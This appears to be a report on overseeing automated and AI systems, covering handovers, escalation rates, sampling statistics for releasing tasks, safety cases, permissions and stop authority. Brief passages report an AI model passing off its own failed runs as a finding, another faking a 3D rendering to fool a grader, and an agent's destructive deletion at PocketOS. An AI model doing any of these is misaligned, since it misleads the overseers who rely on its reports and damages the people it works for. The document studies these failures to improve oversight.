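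Poor flying was part of the cause, and the investigators describe the first control inputs as excessive. But they also found that crews on earlier flights that lost their airspeed readings had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for that failure either, and had often doubted the stall warning. The loss of airspeed was rated "major" in the safety model on the assumption that pilots would stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the fault quickly. Boeing gave MCAS the same rating on a very similar assumption.

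The computers had detected the disagreement, which is why the flight controls changed mode. A message reporting it and giving the pitch and thrust to hold would have shortened the understanding stage considerably, though it might not have saved a crew this startled.

### A structured handover in hospitals

Hospitals hand patients from one doctor to another at every change of shift. Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital and her colleagues tested a routine for this, called I-PASS, in nine hospitals that trained young doctors in paediatrics. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports that, across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%) and preventable harmful events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 (30%).

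The table shows the five elements that the letters stand for, as listed in MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* (2014). The right-hand column applies each one to a claim that an automated system passes to a clerk.

| Element | A claim passed to a clerk |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | The sum at stake and how soon the customer needs it |
| Patient summary | What the customer is claiming and what the system has checked |
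| Action list | What remains to be done, and by when |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may happen next, such as a second invoice, and what to do then |
| Synthesis by receiver | The clerk states in her own words what she will do |

The handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4, so the common objection that checklists take too much time doesn't hold, at least for doctors who had been through the training.

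The study compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group, so something else could have improved in the meantime. That is less likely because the rate of harmful events that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, and healthier patients would probably have had fewer of those too. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the improvement can't all be credited to the five-letter mnemonic. In a later study of 32 hospitals of different kinds, with less outside support, adverse events fell by 47%, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you*.

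The content of the routine transfers to machines better than the conversation does. Two doctors have similar training, and the one going home can answer questions or hear doubt in the other's voice. The last element, repeating the instructions back, works because a colleague who has misunderstood will usually give a wrong summary. A language model can summarize instructions fluently and then fail to follow them, so its summary is weaker evidence that the handover worked. The routine also assumes a couple of quiet minutes per patient, which the crew of Air France 447 did not have. But an automated system doesn't have to leave when a shift ends, so it can keep the task stable while the person catches up, if its designers have provided for that.

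### When many systems ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 customers at its height, and social media videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

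Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a car may occasionally ask a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and Waymo accepts that the delayed answers contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

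Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes how Waymo's remote staff answer questions from cars in unusual situations. This works well as long as the situations are unrelated. In an invented example, 800 cars each ask a question every four hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The staff receive 200 questions an hour, which take 100 minutes to answer, so fewer than two people are busy on average. Five people could answer 600 an hour. If the questions are independent, the hourly number will typically vary by only about √200, or 14, so five people will seldom be short of time.

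When the power fails, each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and sends a question about one in ten of them, which makes 960 questions an hour. The backlog grows by 360 an hour, so after the first hour a new question waits 36 minutes. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, but only because cars stopped in the road waiting for an answer don't send new questions.

An average doesn't account for a cause that affects every car at the same moment. A manager who looked at an ordinary month would have concluded that five people were more than enough. A storm creates the same problem for a claims office. If 5,000 claims arrive in a weekend and the system passes 30% of them to ten clerks, at 15 minutes per claim, the clerks have 375 hours of work, or a full week each.

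Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks it shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Both place the problem in the organisation around the car, though the software could have helped by requesting human input less often. Essentially the same question came up across thousands of cars and signals, and a person could have answered it once for the whole fleet.

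The safe state failed in a similar way. One taxi that stops and waits is a nuisance, but dozens stopped at busy junctions can block an ambulance. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. That is difficult with a system that treats each car separately. Before relying on a safe state, an organisation should ask what happens if every unit enters it together. It can also cap the number of units on the road at what its staff could support on a bad day, or send the units to park at the first sign of a widespread failure.

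### Handovers from AI agents

When an AI agent stops partway through a job, the person who finishes it needs much the same information as a doctor taking over a patient: what the job is, what the agent has done, what remains, what might go wrong and which question they need to answer. They also need to know which completed steps cannot be undone. A log of every action contains most of this, but reading it would take up the time they need to understand the situation.

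An agent's summary can be wrong, so it should point to records that the agent can't edit. When an agent handles a claim, for example, the bank's list of payments is better evidence that the customer has been paid than the agent's statement.

Pausing has to be safe as well. Suppose the agent sends the payment first and marks the claim as paid afterwards. If it stops between the two steps, the claim looks unpaid and the clerk may pay it again. Database designers solved a version of this problem by grouping steps into transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect. An office can't always reverse a payment, but it can have the agent record each payment before sending it, and let the agent pause only when the records match what has happened.

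Somebody also has to decide what the system does when nobody answers its request. A lane-keeping car stops if the driver doesn't respond to its demand to take over. The equivalent for an agent is to leave the risky step undone and tell a named person that the job is waiting. Treating silence as consent would be faster, but risky steps would then go ahead unreviewed whenever staff were busy. Delay can also do harm, since a reservation can expire and a family may need the money for a new boiler, so the office should set a time after which an unanswered question goes to someone else.

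When the clerk hands the job back, the agent needs an update before it continues. If she has corrected the amount from €420 to €380 and the agent resumes from its old notes, it may change the figure back or pay the difference.

The hardest part of the design is deciding how often the agent should escalate (pass a decision to a person instead of proceeding). An agent that asks too rarely makes mistakes that a person would have prevented, as the one at PocketOS did. But asking more often doesn't necessarily catch more mistakes, because people become less attentive as they get more questions.

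Suppose an automated system processes 2,000 claims a month and gets 40 wrong. If it escalates its 200 lowest-confidence claims, and these contain 20 of the errors, clerks who catch 60% of them prevent 12 mistakes. If nervous managers have it escalate 800 claims, containing 32 of the errors, and the clerks now catch only 30%, they prevent between nine and ten mistakes while reviewing four times as many claims. These catch rates are made up, but a lower catch rate when clerks have more to review is consistent with Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts.

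Better questions can ease the trade-off. A clerk who is asked "Approve this claim?" may click yes without thinking, but "The invoice is dated two days before the power cut. Pay anyway?" points to a specific problem the clerk can judge. The agent can collect questions that aren't urgent and ask them together, and it can carry on with steps that are easy to undo while it waits. Yan's experiment suggests that a fixed ban is better than a question for actions that should never happen.

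An office can adjust the threshold for referring claims to clerks from its own records if it counts two things each month: how often clerks changed the outcome of a referred claim, and how many errors turned up in a random sample of claims the system settled alone. If clerks almost never change anything, the system may be referring the wrong claims, or the clerks may have stopped reading them. The office can find out which by planting a few errors in referred claims. If the sample contains many errors, the office should find out what the faulty claims have in common before it has the system refer more claims, because a rule that refers claims with two invoices, for example, would take far less of the clerks' attention than a lower threshold for all claims.

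## How much evidence is enough to release a task?

An office can use records from live claims to adjust a system already in use, but it has no such records before launch. It must judge from a limited number of checks whether the system may settle claims without a clerk's review. The number of checks needed depends mainly on the office's error tolerance, which is the highest share of wrong results it will accept among those released without review.

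### Benchmark scores

The first evidence most buyers see is a benchmark score, a model's result on a fixed set of test tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared such scores with performance on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable was 17 points higher. A buyer who relied on the index would have treated the two as interchangeable.

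*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores work by the share of items it satisfies on a grading list, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model can take over 65% of the job. The best models in the earlier round averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who didn't know about the limit could easily have believed it.

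Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. They may also supply information that a worker would have to find. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis makes this criticism of GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work whose prompts contain every detail the model needs. A claims clerk, by contrast, often has to discover for herself that an invoice is missing.

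The ranking of models also changes with the tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test called Agents' Last Exam, the reverse of Epoch's order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed Astra first on SemiAnalysis's own benchmark of 206 tasks but found it bad at software engineering. All of these results could be correct, but none of them covers spoiled food.

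Even a test in the right field can overstate a model's reliability if it counts the best of several attempts. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, the best model solved 21.5% of the accounting tasks at least once in eight tries, but no model solved more than 2.6% of them on all eight. An office that runs each claim through the model once cannot tell whether that attempt succeeded just from the model's best-of-eight score.

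Testing a model on a few of one's own tasks takes little time. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher chose three tasks that people had done at Epoch and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it. The agents failed all three. Such tests can also support releasing a task. By October 2026, Epoch had dropped a basic chart task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But three tasks are too few to show that a system makes few errors, though they can be enough to expose a bad one.

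### Releasing a task in stages

An office can gather evidence from its own claims without risking much money if it gives the system authority gradually. It can start with shadow operation, a trial in which the system works on real claims but the office uses its output only for comparison with the clerks' decisions.

| Stage | Who settles the claim | What the office can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Clerks, who don't see the system's decision | How often the system is wrong on live claims |
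| Full review | A clerk, who approves or corrects each decision of the system | Whether clerks catch its errors, and how long that takes |
| Sampled review | The system, while clerks check a random one in five before payment | Whether errors stay rare when most claims go unread |
| Release within limits | The system, for stated types and amounts, while clerks check a smaller random sample | Whether the error rate is changing |

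Shadow operation gives the cleanest measurement, because a clerk who hasn't seen the system's answer can't just agree with it. The clerks do the task anyway, so most of the extra work is sorting out disagreements. Someone else has to do this, since the clerk may be the one who is wrong. That person should also check some of the agreements, in case the clerk and the system made the same mistake.

But a shadow system never deals with the consequences of its own decisions. If it decides to ask a customer for a clearer photograph, no request goes out, and the office can't see what it would have done with the reply. Customers also won't change their behaviour in response to a system that hasn't paid anybody yet. This is why the later stages are necessary, and rushing through them after a good shadow result would waste much of their value.

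In the third and fourth stages, the office has to estimate the error rate from a random sample of claims. It should also let clerks check claims that look odd, since they will probably find more errors per hour that way, but it can't base the estimate on those claims.

The office should also write down in advance which results will send the system back a stage. Once it has moved half its clerks to other work, going back is expensive, and people will find reasons to dismiss last week's errors. Suppose clerks check 50 random claims a week and return to full review if they find three or more errors. If the system's true error rate is 1%, the rule will cause a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If the rate jumps to 10%, the rule has an 89% chance of catching it in the first week. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance is only 46% each week, so the office might not notice for two or three weeks.

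Some events, such as a payment above the limit or a storm that doubles the number of claims, call for taking the task back from the system without counting errors first.

### How many results to check

Suppose the office will tolerate errors in up to 5% of the claims it releases. If the system's true error rate were exactly 5%, each decision would have a 0.95 chance of being right. The chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all right would be 0.95 multiplied by itself n times, or 0.95ⁿ. The office wants such a system to pass the test no more than 5% of the time:

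0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The office therefore needs 59 checked results without an error. A system with an error rate of 5% has about a 5% chance of passing that test, and a worse system has less. This is what 95% confidence means here, though people often misread it as a 95% chance that a system which passes is good enough. If the office tested 20 systems that all had an error rate of 5%, about one would pass, and it would be no better than the rest.

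If the office wants to allow one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one, which could fall on any of the n claims:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. For a tolerance of 1% and no errors, the condition is 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 checks. When a test has no errors, dividing 3 by the tolerance gives approximately the number of checks needed.

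Good systems often fail the smallest test. The table shows how often a system with a true error rate of 2%, well below a 5% tolerance, would pass tests of different sizes.

| Errors allowed | Checks needed | Chance that the 2% system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

An office that chose 59 checks to save time would reject this system seven times out of ten. Its manager might then conclude that the technology wasn't ready, when the problem was that the test was too small.

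The office has to choose the size of the test before it starts. If it plans 59 checks, finds one error, and carries on to 93 in the hope of finding no more, a bad system gets two chances to pass. A system with a 5% error rate would then pass 7.5% of the time, instead of 4.8% with the first test alone.

Testing several release rules at once creates a similar problem on a larger scale. The office might, for example, try ten confidence thresholds and keep whichever gives a clean test. If all ten have a true error rate of 5%, and each is tested on its own 59 claims, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of passing a bad rule by the number of rules. With ten rules, each is allowed a 0.5% chance, which requires 104 clean results instead of 59.

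### Cho and Sun's method

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a way to test many release rules together while limiting the chance of choosing a bad one. The method is designed for a common arrangement in which one AI model, the generator, proposes an answer and another, the verifier, returns feedback and a score between 0 and 1. If the score is too low, the generator tries again.

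A release rule here consists of a minimum score and a limit on attempts. For example, the rule might release the first answer that scores at least 0.95 within four attempts, and send the task to a human expert if no answer does. Raising the minimum score or allowing fewer attempts never increases the share of tasks the system completes. Either change may lower the share of errors, but somebody has to check the answers to find out whether it does.

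The method works as follows:

1. The organisation sets its error tolerance, the chance it will accept of approving a rule that exceeds it, the rules to test and the number of expert checks.
2. For each pilot task, the computer picks one of the thresholds at random and runs the two models until an answer passes or the attempts run out.
3. An expert marks each passing answer right or wrong. Tasks with no passing answer go on record too, because they count towards the share of work the rule would leave to people. The pilot ends when the experts have judged the planned number of answers.
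4. Each judgement counts for every rule that would have released that same answer. If an answer first passed on the third attempt, it is evidence about limits of three, four or more attempts at that threshold. It usually isn't evidence about other thresholds, where a different answer might have come out first.
5. For each rule, the organisation calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were exactly at the tolerance. This is the calculation that gave 59 and 93.
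6. It then goes through the rules from the strongest evidence to the weakest, with allowance for the weight it gave each one in advance. The first must meet a very strict standard. Each approval relaxes the standard a little for the rest, and the first failure ends the process.
7. Among the approved rules, it chooses the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If it approved none, experts continue to do everything.

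Cho and Sun prove that this procedure keeps the chance of choosing a rule with too many errors below the level set in the first step. The proof assumes that the pilot tasks are independent draws from the work the system will later do, and that nobody changes either model or how the models are run. It makes no assumption about how the models work or whether the verifier's scores are informative.

### A trial on financial questions

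Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, such as how fast a division's sales grew in its best year. They set aside 1,000 questions to test the chosen rules and used the rest for the pilot. The tolerance was 5%, the accepted chance of a bad choice was 10%, and the candidates were three thresholds with up to ten attempts each. Letting the generator revise its work raised the share of pilot questions it got right from 53.60% at the first attempt to 88.65% by the tenth. But if every answer had been released at that point, more than 11% would have been wrong.

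The average share of questions that the system could answer without review rose from 2.50% after 1,000 expert checks to 24.17% after 5,000. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

An organisation using the method would be able to delegate a quarter of the work or none of it, and extra checks would improve its chances of getting approval. The averages rise gradually because they come from repeating the whole pilot 30 times at each number of checks. With 1,000 checks, the method approved a rule in three of the 30 pilots and left everything to experts in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29. That rule required the verifier's maximum score within ten attempts, and it released 25% of the test questions. The error rate is steady because it is largely that rule's result on one set of questions, which was three wrong answers out of 250.

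Cho and Sun also tried relying on the verifier alone, releasing an answer after several high scores in a row, but this did worse. With thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, it released 77% to 87% of the answers, but 5.72% to 8.17% of them were wrong. With a threshold of 1.00, it made no errors but released at most 1.30% of the answers.

Five thousand checks is a lot of work to delegate a quarter of the tasks. In an office that handles 2,000 claims a month, delegating a quarter would spare the clerks 500 a month. If a check takes as long as settling a claim, it would take ten months to save as much time as the checks took. Rules with lower thresholds let through far more answers for the experts to judge, so they took up much of the work, even though the method hardly ever chose them.

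An office could probably manage with fewer checks by using one batch to pick a promising rule and a fresh batch to test only that rule. By the arithmetic above, a rule with a true error rate of 1.2% would have about a 96% chance of passing a test that allows up to five errors in 208 checks. If the chosen rule fails, though, the office has to start again with new claims. The first batch also can't count towards the test, because the office picked the rule for doing well on it.

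The amount of evidence needed depends most on the margin between the system's true error rate and the tolerance. Cho and Sun show that the number of checks grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many checks. In their simulations with a tolerance of 10%, a system with an error rate five points below the tolerance needed 600 checks to have a good chance of reaching its automation target. With a margin of one point, it needed 16,300. They also prove that no method of selecting answers for review can avoid this scaling.

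In a separate trial on 1,676 of the harder questions, the method approved nothing at a tolerance of 5% in any of 30 pilots, even after 800 checks. Yet the strict rule's error rate in the pilot data was only 1.48%. When Cho and Sun raised the tolerance to 10%, 22 of the 30 pilots approved that rule after 800 checks. The rule was equally accurate in both cases, but the organisation didn't have enough evidence to meet the stricter standard. When the method refuses approval, a manager should therefore ask whether the system made too many errors or the experts made too few checks.

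### When the result no longer applies

These numbers describe only the claims in the test, and later claims may differ, for example after a storm. Random checks after launch are the main protection against this, because they cover current claims. They work best if the office also counts errors by type of claim. If one claim in 50 is for illness, a weekly sample of 50 will contain about one, and the system could get most illness claims wrong for months without raising the overall error rate much.

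Errors also tend to occur together, but the calculation assumes they are independent. Fifty-nine claims from the same power cut, with receipts from the same supermarket, are closer to one piece of evidence than to 59.

The guarantee ends as soon as the model changes. Suppliers release new models every few weeks, so the office needs a way to test again that takes little of the clerks' time. It can keep the claims that clerks have already judged and run the new model on them. If the new model agrees with the old one on 1,940 of 2,000 claims, the clerks have to judge only its answers on the other 60. This is a good way to find new mistakes, but the office should still check a fresh random sample, because developers may have adjusted the system until it did well on the stored claims.

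A change in an agent's software environment can matter as much as a new model. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, a test that ran the same models in different software environments. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded in 56% of attempts in one environment and 38.1% in another. An office that gives its agent new tools should therefore treat the agent as a new system. The office also may not know which model it tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps passed some questions for Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer.

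The error count also depends on the judgment of the people doing the counting. Under30CEO reports that experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval. Cho and Sun avoided this problem by using a corrected automatic grader instead of experts and dropping 377 questions whose answers they couldn't settle from the source. An office can't drop a customer's claim just because it is ambiguous. Before the test, it could have two clerks judge the same claims separately. If they often disagree, the office should settle what counts as an error before counting errors.

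When clerks miss errors, a system looks more accurate than it is. If they overlook a fifth of the errors, a system that gets 5% of claims wrong will appear to get 4% wrong. The office then needs 74 clean checks instead of 59, and if clerks overlook half, it needs 119. The office can plant errors to estimate roughly how many the clerks miss.

Clerks also have to check the underlying work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes how an AI model faked a rendering, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Similarly, a claims clerk who reads the system's summary but not the invoice could miss an error. The system can also reach a correct result by an unsafe method. UA.News reports that in about 10% of attempts on ShellBench, the agent broke a safety requirement even though the result was generally right. The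 office should therefore count a correctly paid claim as an error if the system revealed another customer's details while processing it.

### Rare disasters and safety cases

An average error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Two systems might each get 1% of claims wrong, but one is out by €10 each time and the other occasionally sends €50,000 to a criminal. Sampling is a poor way to tell them apart. If a disastrous mistake happens once in 10,000 claims, a test of 299 claims has a 97% chance of missing it. To show with 95% confidence that it happens less often than that, the office would need to check 29,956 claims, or about 15 months of all its claims, without finding a single case, and even once in 10,000 would be far too often for a mistake that could kill somebody.

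Industries with rare but terrible accidents have had to find another kind of evidence. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators of offshore installations in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. It starts with one overall claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support directly.

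The claims office's overall claim might be that the system can safely settle food spoilage claims of up to €500 without review. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of its decisions are wrong | 208 random claims from shadow operation, with at most five errors |
| It can't make a payment above €500 | The payment software rejects larger sums, and testers failed to get one through |
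| A flaw that affects every claim can't cost more than €25,000 in a day | The payment software stops at a daily total, and only a person can restart it |
| The evidence still applies | Weekly random checks, and a list of changes that withdraw approval |

Only the first claim depends mainly on sampling. The second and third concern what happens when the model goes wrong rather than how often it does. If the software blocks a €50,000 payment, nobody has to estimate the chance of one, and a tester can check the limit in an afternoon. The limits have to be outside the model, because otherwise they depend on the behaviour they are supposed to guard against.

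The obvious weakness of safety cases is that people write them for systems they want to use. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its writers had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe. They treated the safety case as a document to complete instead of a search for hazards.

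A safety case can't cover a hazard that nobody has thought of, so the office should give the draft to somebody with no stake in the launch and ask her to find what it missed. She might point out that the €500 limit applies to each payment, so a fraudster could send 40 claims. The office can also write beside each claim in the safety case what would prove it wrong, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later. For the daily limit, that could be a test in which two payments that together exceed the limit go out at the same moment and both get through.

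Some tasks have no equivalent of a payment limit. When a system chooses drug doses, even a dose within the range that doctors normally prescribe may be right for one patient and kill another. The case for release then has to rest on another safeguard, such as a pharmacist who works out the dose independently before the patient receives it. If the hospital can't find a reliable safeguard, more sampling won't make up for the lack of one, and the hospital should leave the decision to its doctors.

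## Who needs the authority, the permissions and the responsibility?

A payment limit protects the claims office only if somebody set it correctly and the system can't change it. Somebody also has to be able to stop the system when the limit turns out to be wrong, and to answer to the customers affected. Most of these arrangements take staff time and bring no visible benefit in an ordinary month.

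### Permissions no wider than the task

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program runs with only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from any error, including errors nobody predicted. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists excessive system access as one way a poorly designed AI system can open a new path for attackers.

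An agent should have its own account. If it uses a clerk's login, it can do everything the clerk can, and the log won't show which of them acted. Each permission should specify what the agent may do as well as where, which the token at PocketOS did not. Permissions also need to be checked together. Reading medical letters and sending emails are both ordinary parts of claims work, but an agent that can do both can send a customer's diagnosis to a stranger.

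Narrow permissions cause interruptions. If the agent handles 2,000 claims a month and lacks access it needs on one in 50, it stops 40 times. At ten minutes each, the clerks lose nearly seven hours. An administrator tired of the complaints can recover those hours by granting access to everything, but that also removes the protection. A better way is to record which permissions the agent uses during shadow operation and withdraw the rest, although the agent will then lose any it needs only once a year.

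### Irreversible actions and backups

Banks commonly require one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. Similarly, an office can have an agent prepare an irreversible action and a person release it from an account the agent can't use. This guards against a single mistake that nobody can correct. The approver should see the action's effect as the bank or database reports it, because the agent's own description may contain the same mistake as the action.

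Requiring approval delays work and takes up people's attention, which Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests runs out quickly. The list of actions that need approval therefore has to be short. About 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's earlier sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, if only irreversible actions needed approval, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need four approvals instead of 500. The share would be higher in an office that mostly sends payments and letters, so it makes more sense for such an office to hold ordinary payments for a day and require separate approval only for large ones.

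People will sometimes approve the wrong thing, and an agent may find a destructive action that nobody thought to list. Backups let the office recover in those cases, but not if the agent's credentials can delete them. The office needs at least one copy under a separate account, with a password that the agent can't obtain. Somebody has to restore that copy every few months to check that the office could work from it, and somebody with the password has to be reachable at weekends.

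Even a good backup can't retract an email that has been sent. An office that settles about 100 claims a working day can also lose a day's work if it makes only one copy a night. If an agent enters wrong amounts for three weeks, three weeks of backups will contain them, so the office also needs copies from before the errors began. Keeping those copies may conflict with its duty to delete customers' data.

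### A named owner and the power to stop

The first action recommended in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* is to appoint a named executive accountable for the risks from both attackers' use of AI and the organisation's own. This prevents a known problem from going unaddressed because nobody is responsible for deciding what to do. The role takes some of a senior person's time, and an executive who owns thirty systems may only have time to sign off on them.

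Clerks who see a system's work usually lack the power to stop it, which belongs to executives who rarely see that work. The office can solve this by letting anyone who works with the system stop it, but only the owner restart it. Toyota's assembly lines have long worked in a similar way. Any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem in time.

Stopping the system must be easy and carry little personal risk for the person who does it. Suppose halting the claims system for an afternoon costs €400 in delays and overtime, and a serious fault would cost €20,000 by the next morning. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a fault is above 2%. A clerk who stops the system at a 2% chance will be wrong 49 times in 50, and if her manager demands an explanation each time, she will learn to wait until she is sure. In its guidance, ASD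 asks boards to accept in advance that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable because of urgent security fixes. A board could also accept in advance that its automated systems will sometimes be stopped, so that a clerk doesn't have to weigh the company's revenue against her doubts.

The authority to stop a system is useful only if there is time to exercise it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and only a technical limit or a delay could have stopped it. Stopping a system also becomes more disruptive as the office comes to depend on it. Once nobody remembers how to settle a claim by hand, the office can still switch the system off but would struggle to settle claims without it.

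### How many systems one person can oversee

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can control at once. A simple estimate is:

number of systems = (time working alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention

If an agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs a clerk for three minutes, she can oversee (27 + 3) ÷ 3 = 10 agents. If she also needs two minutes to recall each case, the figure falls to (27 + 5) ÷ 5, or about six. An office with 60 agents would then need ten clerks instead of six. Even ten is optimistic, because the formula assumes that no two agents need the same clerk at once. San Francisco's robotaxis showed that this assumption is unsafe.

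Limiting the number of systems each person oversees prevents a situation where the overseer has every formal power but never checks the work. The limit means paying more overseers, and since offices often buy a system to reduce payroll, managers probably find this condition the hardest to accept. The office can check whether its limit is realistic by measuring how long agents wait for an answer and how many approvals take only a second or two.

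### Two guides and how far anyone has tested them

The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, published *Guidance on human and organisational factors aspects of implementing new technologies* in 2017. According to the foreword, organisations too often introduce a technology simply because it is available. The guidance recommends that they ask instead whether the technology will be beneficial, whether it will affect their level of risk, and whether the workforce will accept it. To assess risk, an organisation considers who will use the technology, where, how it might change their work, and what else they might use it for. To assess acceptance, it considers whether users helped to choose the technology and whether anyone will evaluate it once it is in use.

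The Energy Institute counts a technology as new if it is new to the workplace, however long others have used it. A claims system with a thousand satisfied customers is therefore still new to an organisation that has never used it. The guidance uses case studies to illustrate why its questions matter, but these don't test whether organisations that ask the questions have fewer failures.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) presents the Human–AI Integration Framework for teams that share their work with AI. Before delegating a task, the team names a person who is accountable for the result and rates the task on four points: how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much an error would matter, and how well the AI has done on that type of task so far. The ratings place the task in one of four tiers or rule out using AI for it.

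| Tier | Who does the work | Checks | Successful cycles needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | A person, with AI support | Part of the person's own work | 3 |
| 2. Supervised | The AI | A person reviews everything before use | 5 |
| 3. Monitored | The AI | A sample, starting at 20%, plus automated checks | 8 |
| 4. Bounded | The AI, within set limits | Monitoring of the limits and periodic audits | None, as this is the top |

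Moving down is much easier than moving up. A critical error or a shortage of reviewers is enough reason to move down, and any team member can trigger the move without formal approval. In effect, the rule on reviewers also limits how many systems people oversee.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Handling claims for spoiled food, for example, is a well-defined task that is partly verifiable. The system has an established record, and an error would reach a customer at moderate cost. Under HAIF this is tier 2, so a clerk reviews every claim. If the office rates the cost of an error as low, the task moves to tier 3 and most claims go unread. If somebody points out that nobody can verify what was in the freezer, it drops to tier 1. The matrix also has no row for a system with a mature record on work that is only moderately easy to verify, which this system would have in time.

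Bara acknowledges that nobody has yet tested HAIF in the field. The paper demonstrates it on an invented six-person software team, which spends about 30 minutes of each planning session classifying the work. The numbers of cycles and the sampling rates are reasoned estimates. HAIF also assumes that people can raise concerns at work without penalty, and offices where they can't may need the framework most. Its four ratings don't cover what the automated system can access or whether anyone can undo the system's actions, so HAIF would have to be used with separate limits on permissions.

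### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because she protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Three Mile Island, a panel light showed only that the signal to close a valve had been sent. The valve was stuck open, and the operators misread the state of the reactor for more than two hours.

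The prosecution after Uber's crash in Tempe only partly fits the idea. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company, but later charged the safety operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she was partly to blame. But the criminal case didn't address Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and switch off the car's own braking.

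Elish's cases show how the wrong person can be blamed but not how often this happens, and each one requires a judgement about how much control the operator really had. Suppose a clerk in the claims office must approve 400 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If she approves a claim with a forged invoice, the log shows her name and the time. Before blaming her, the office should ask whether she could see the invoice, whether 72 seconds was enough to read it, and what would have happened to her if she had approved only 200 claims.

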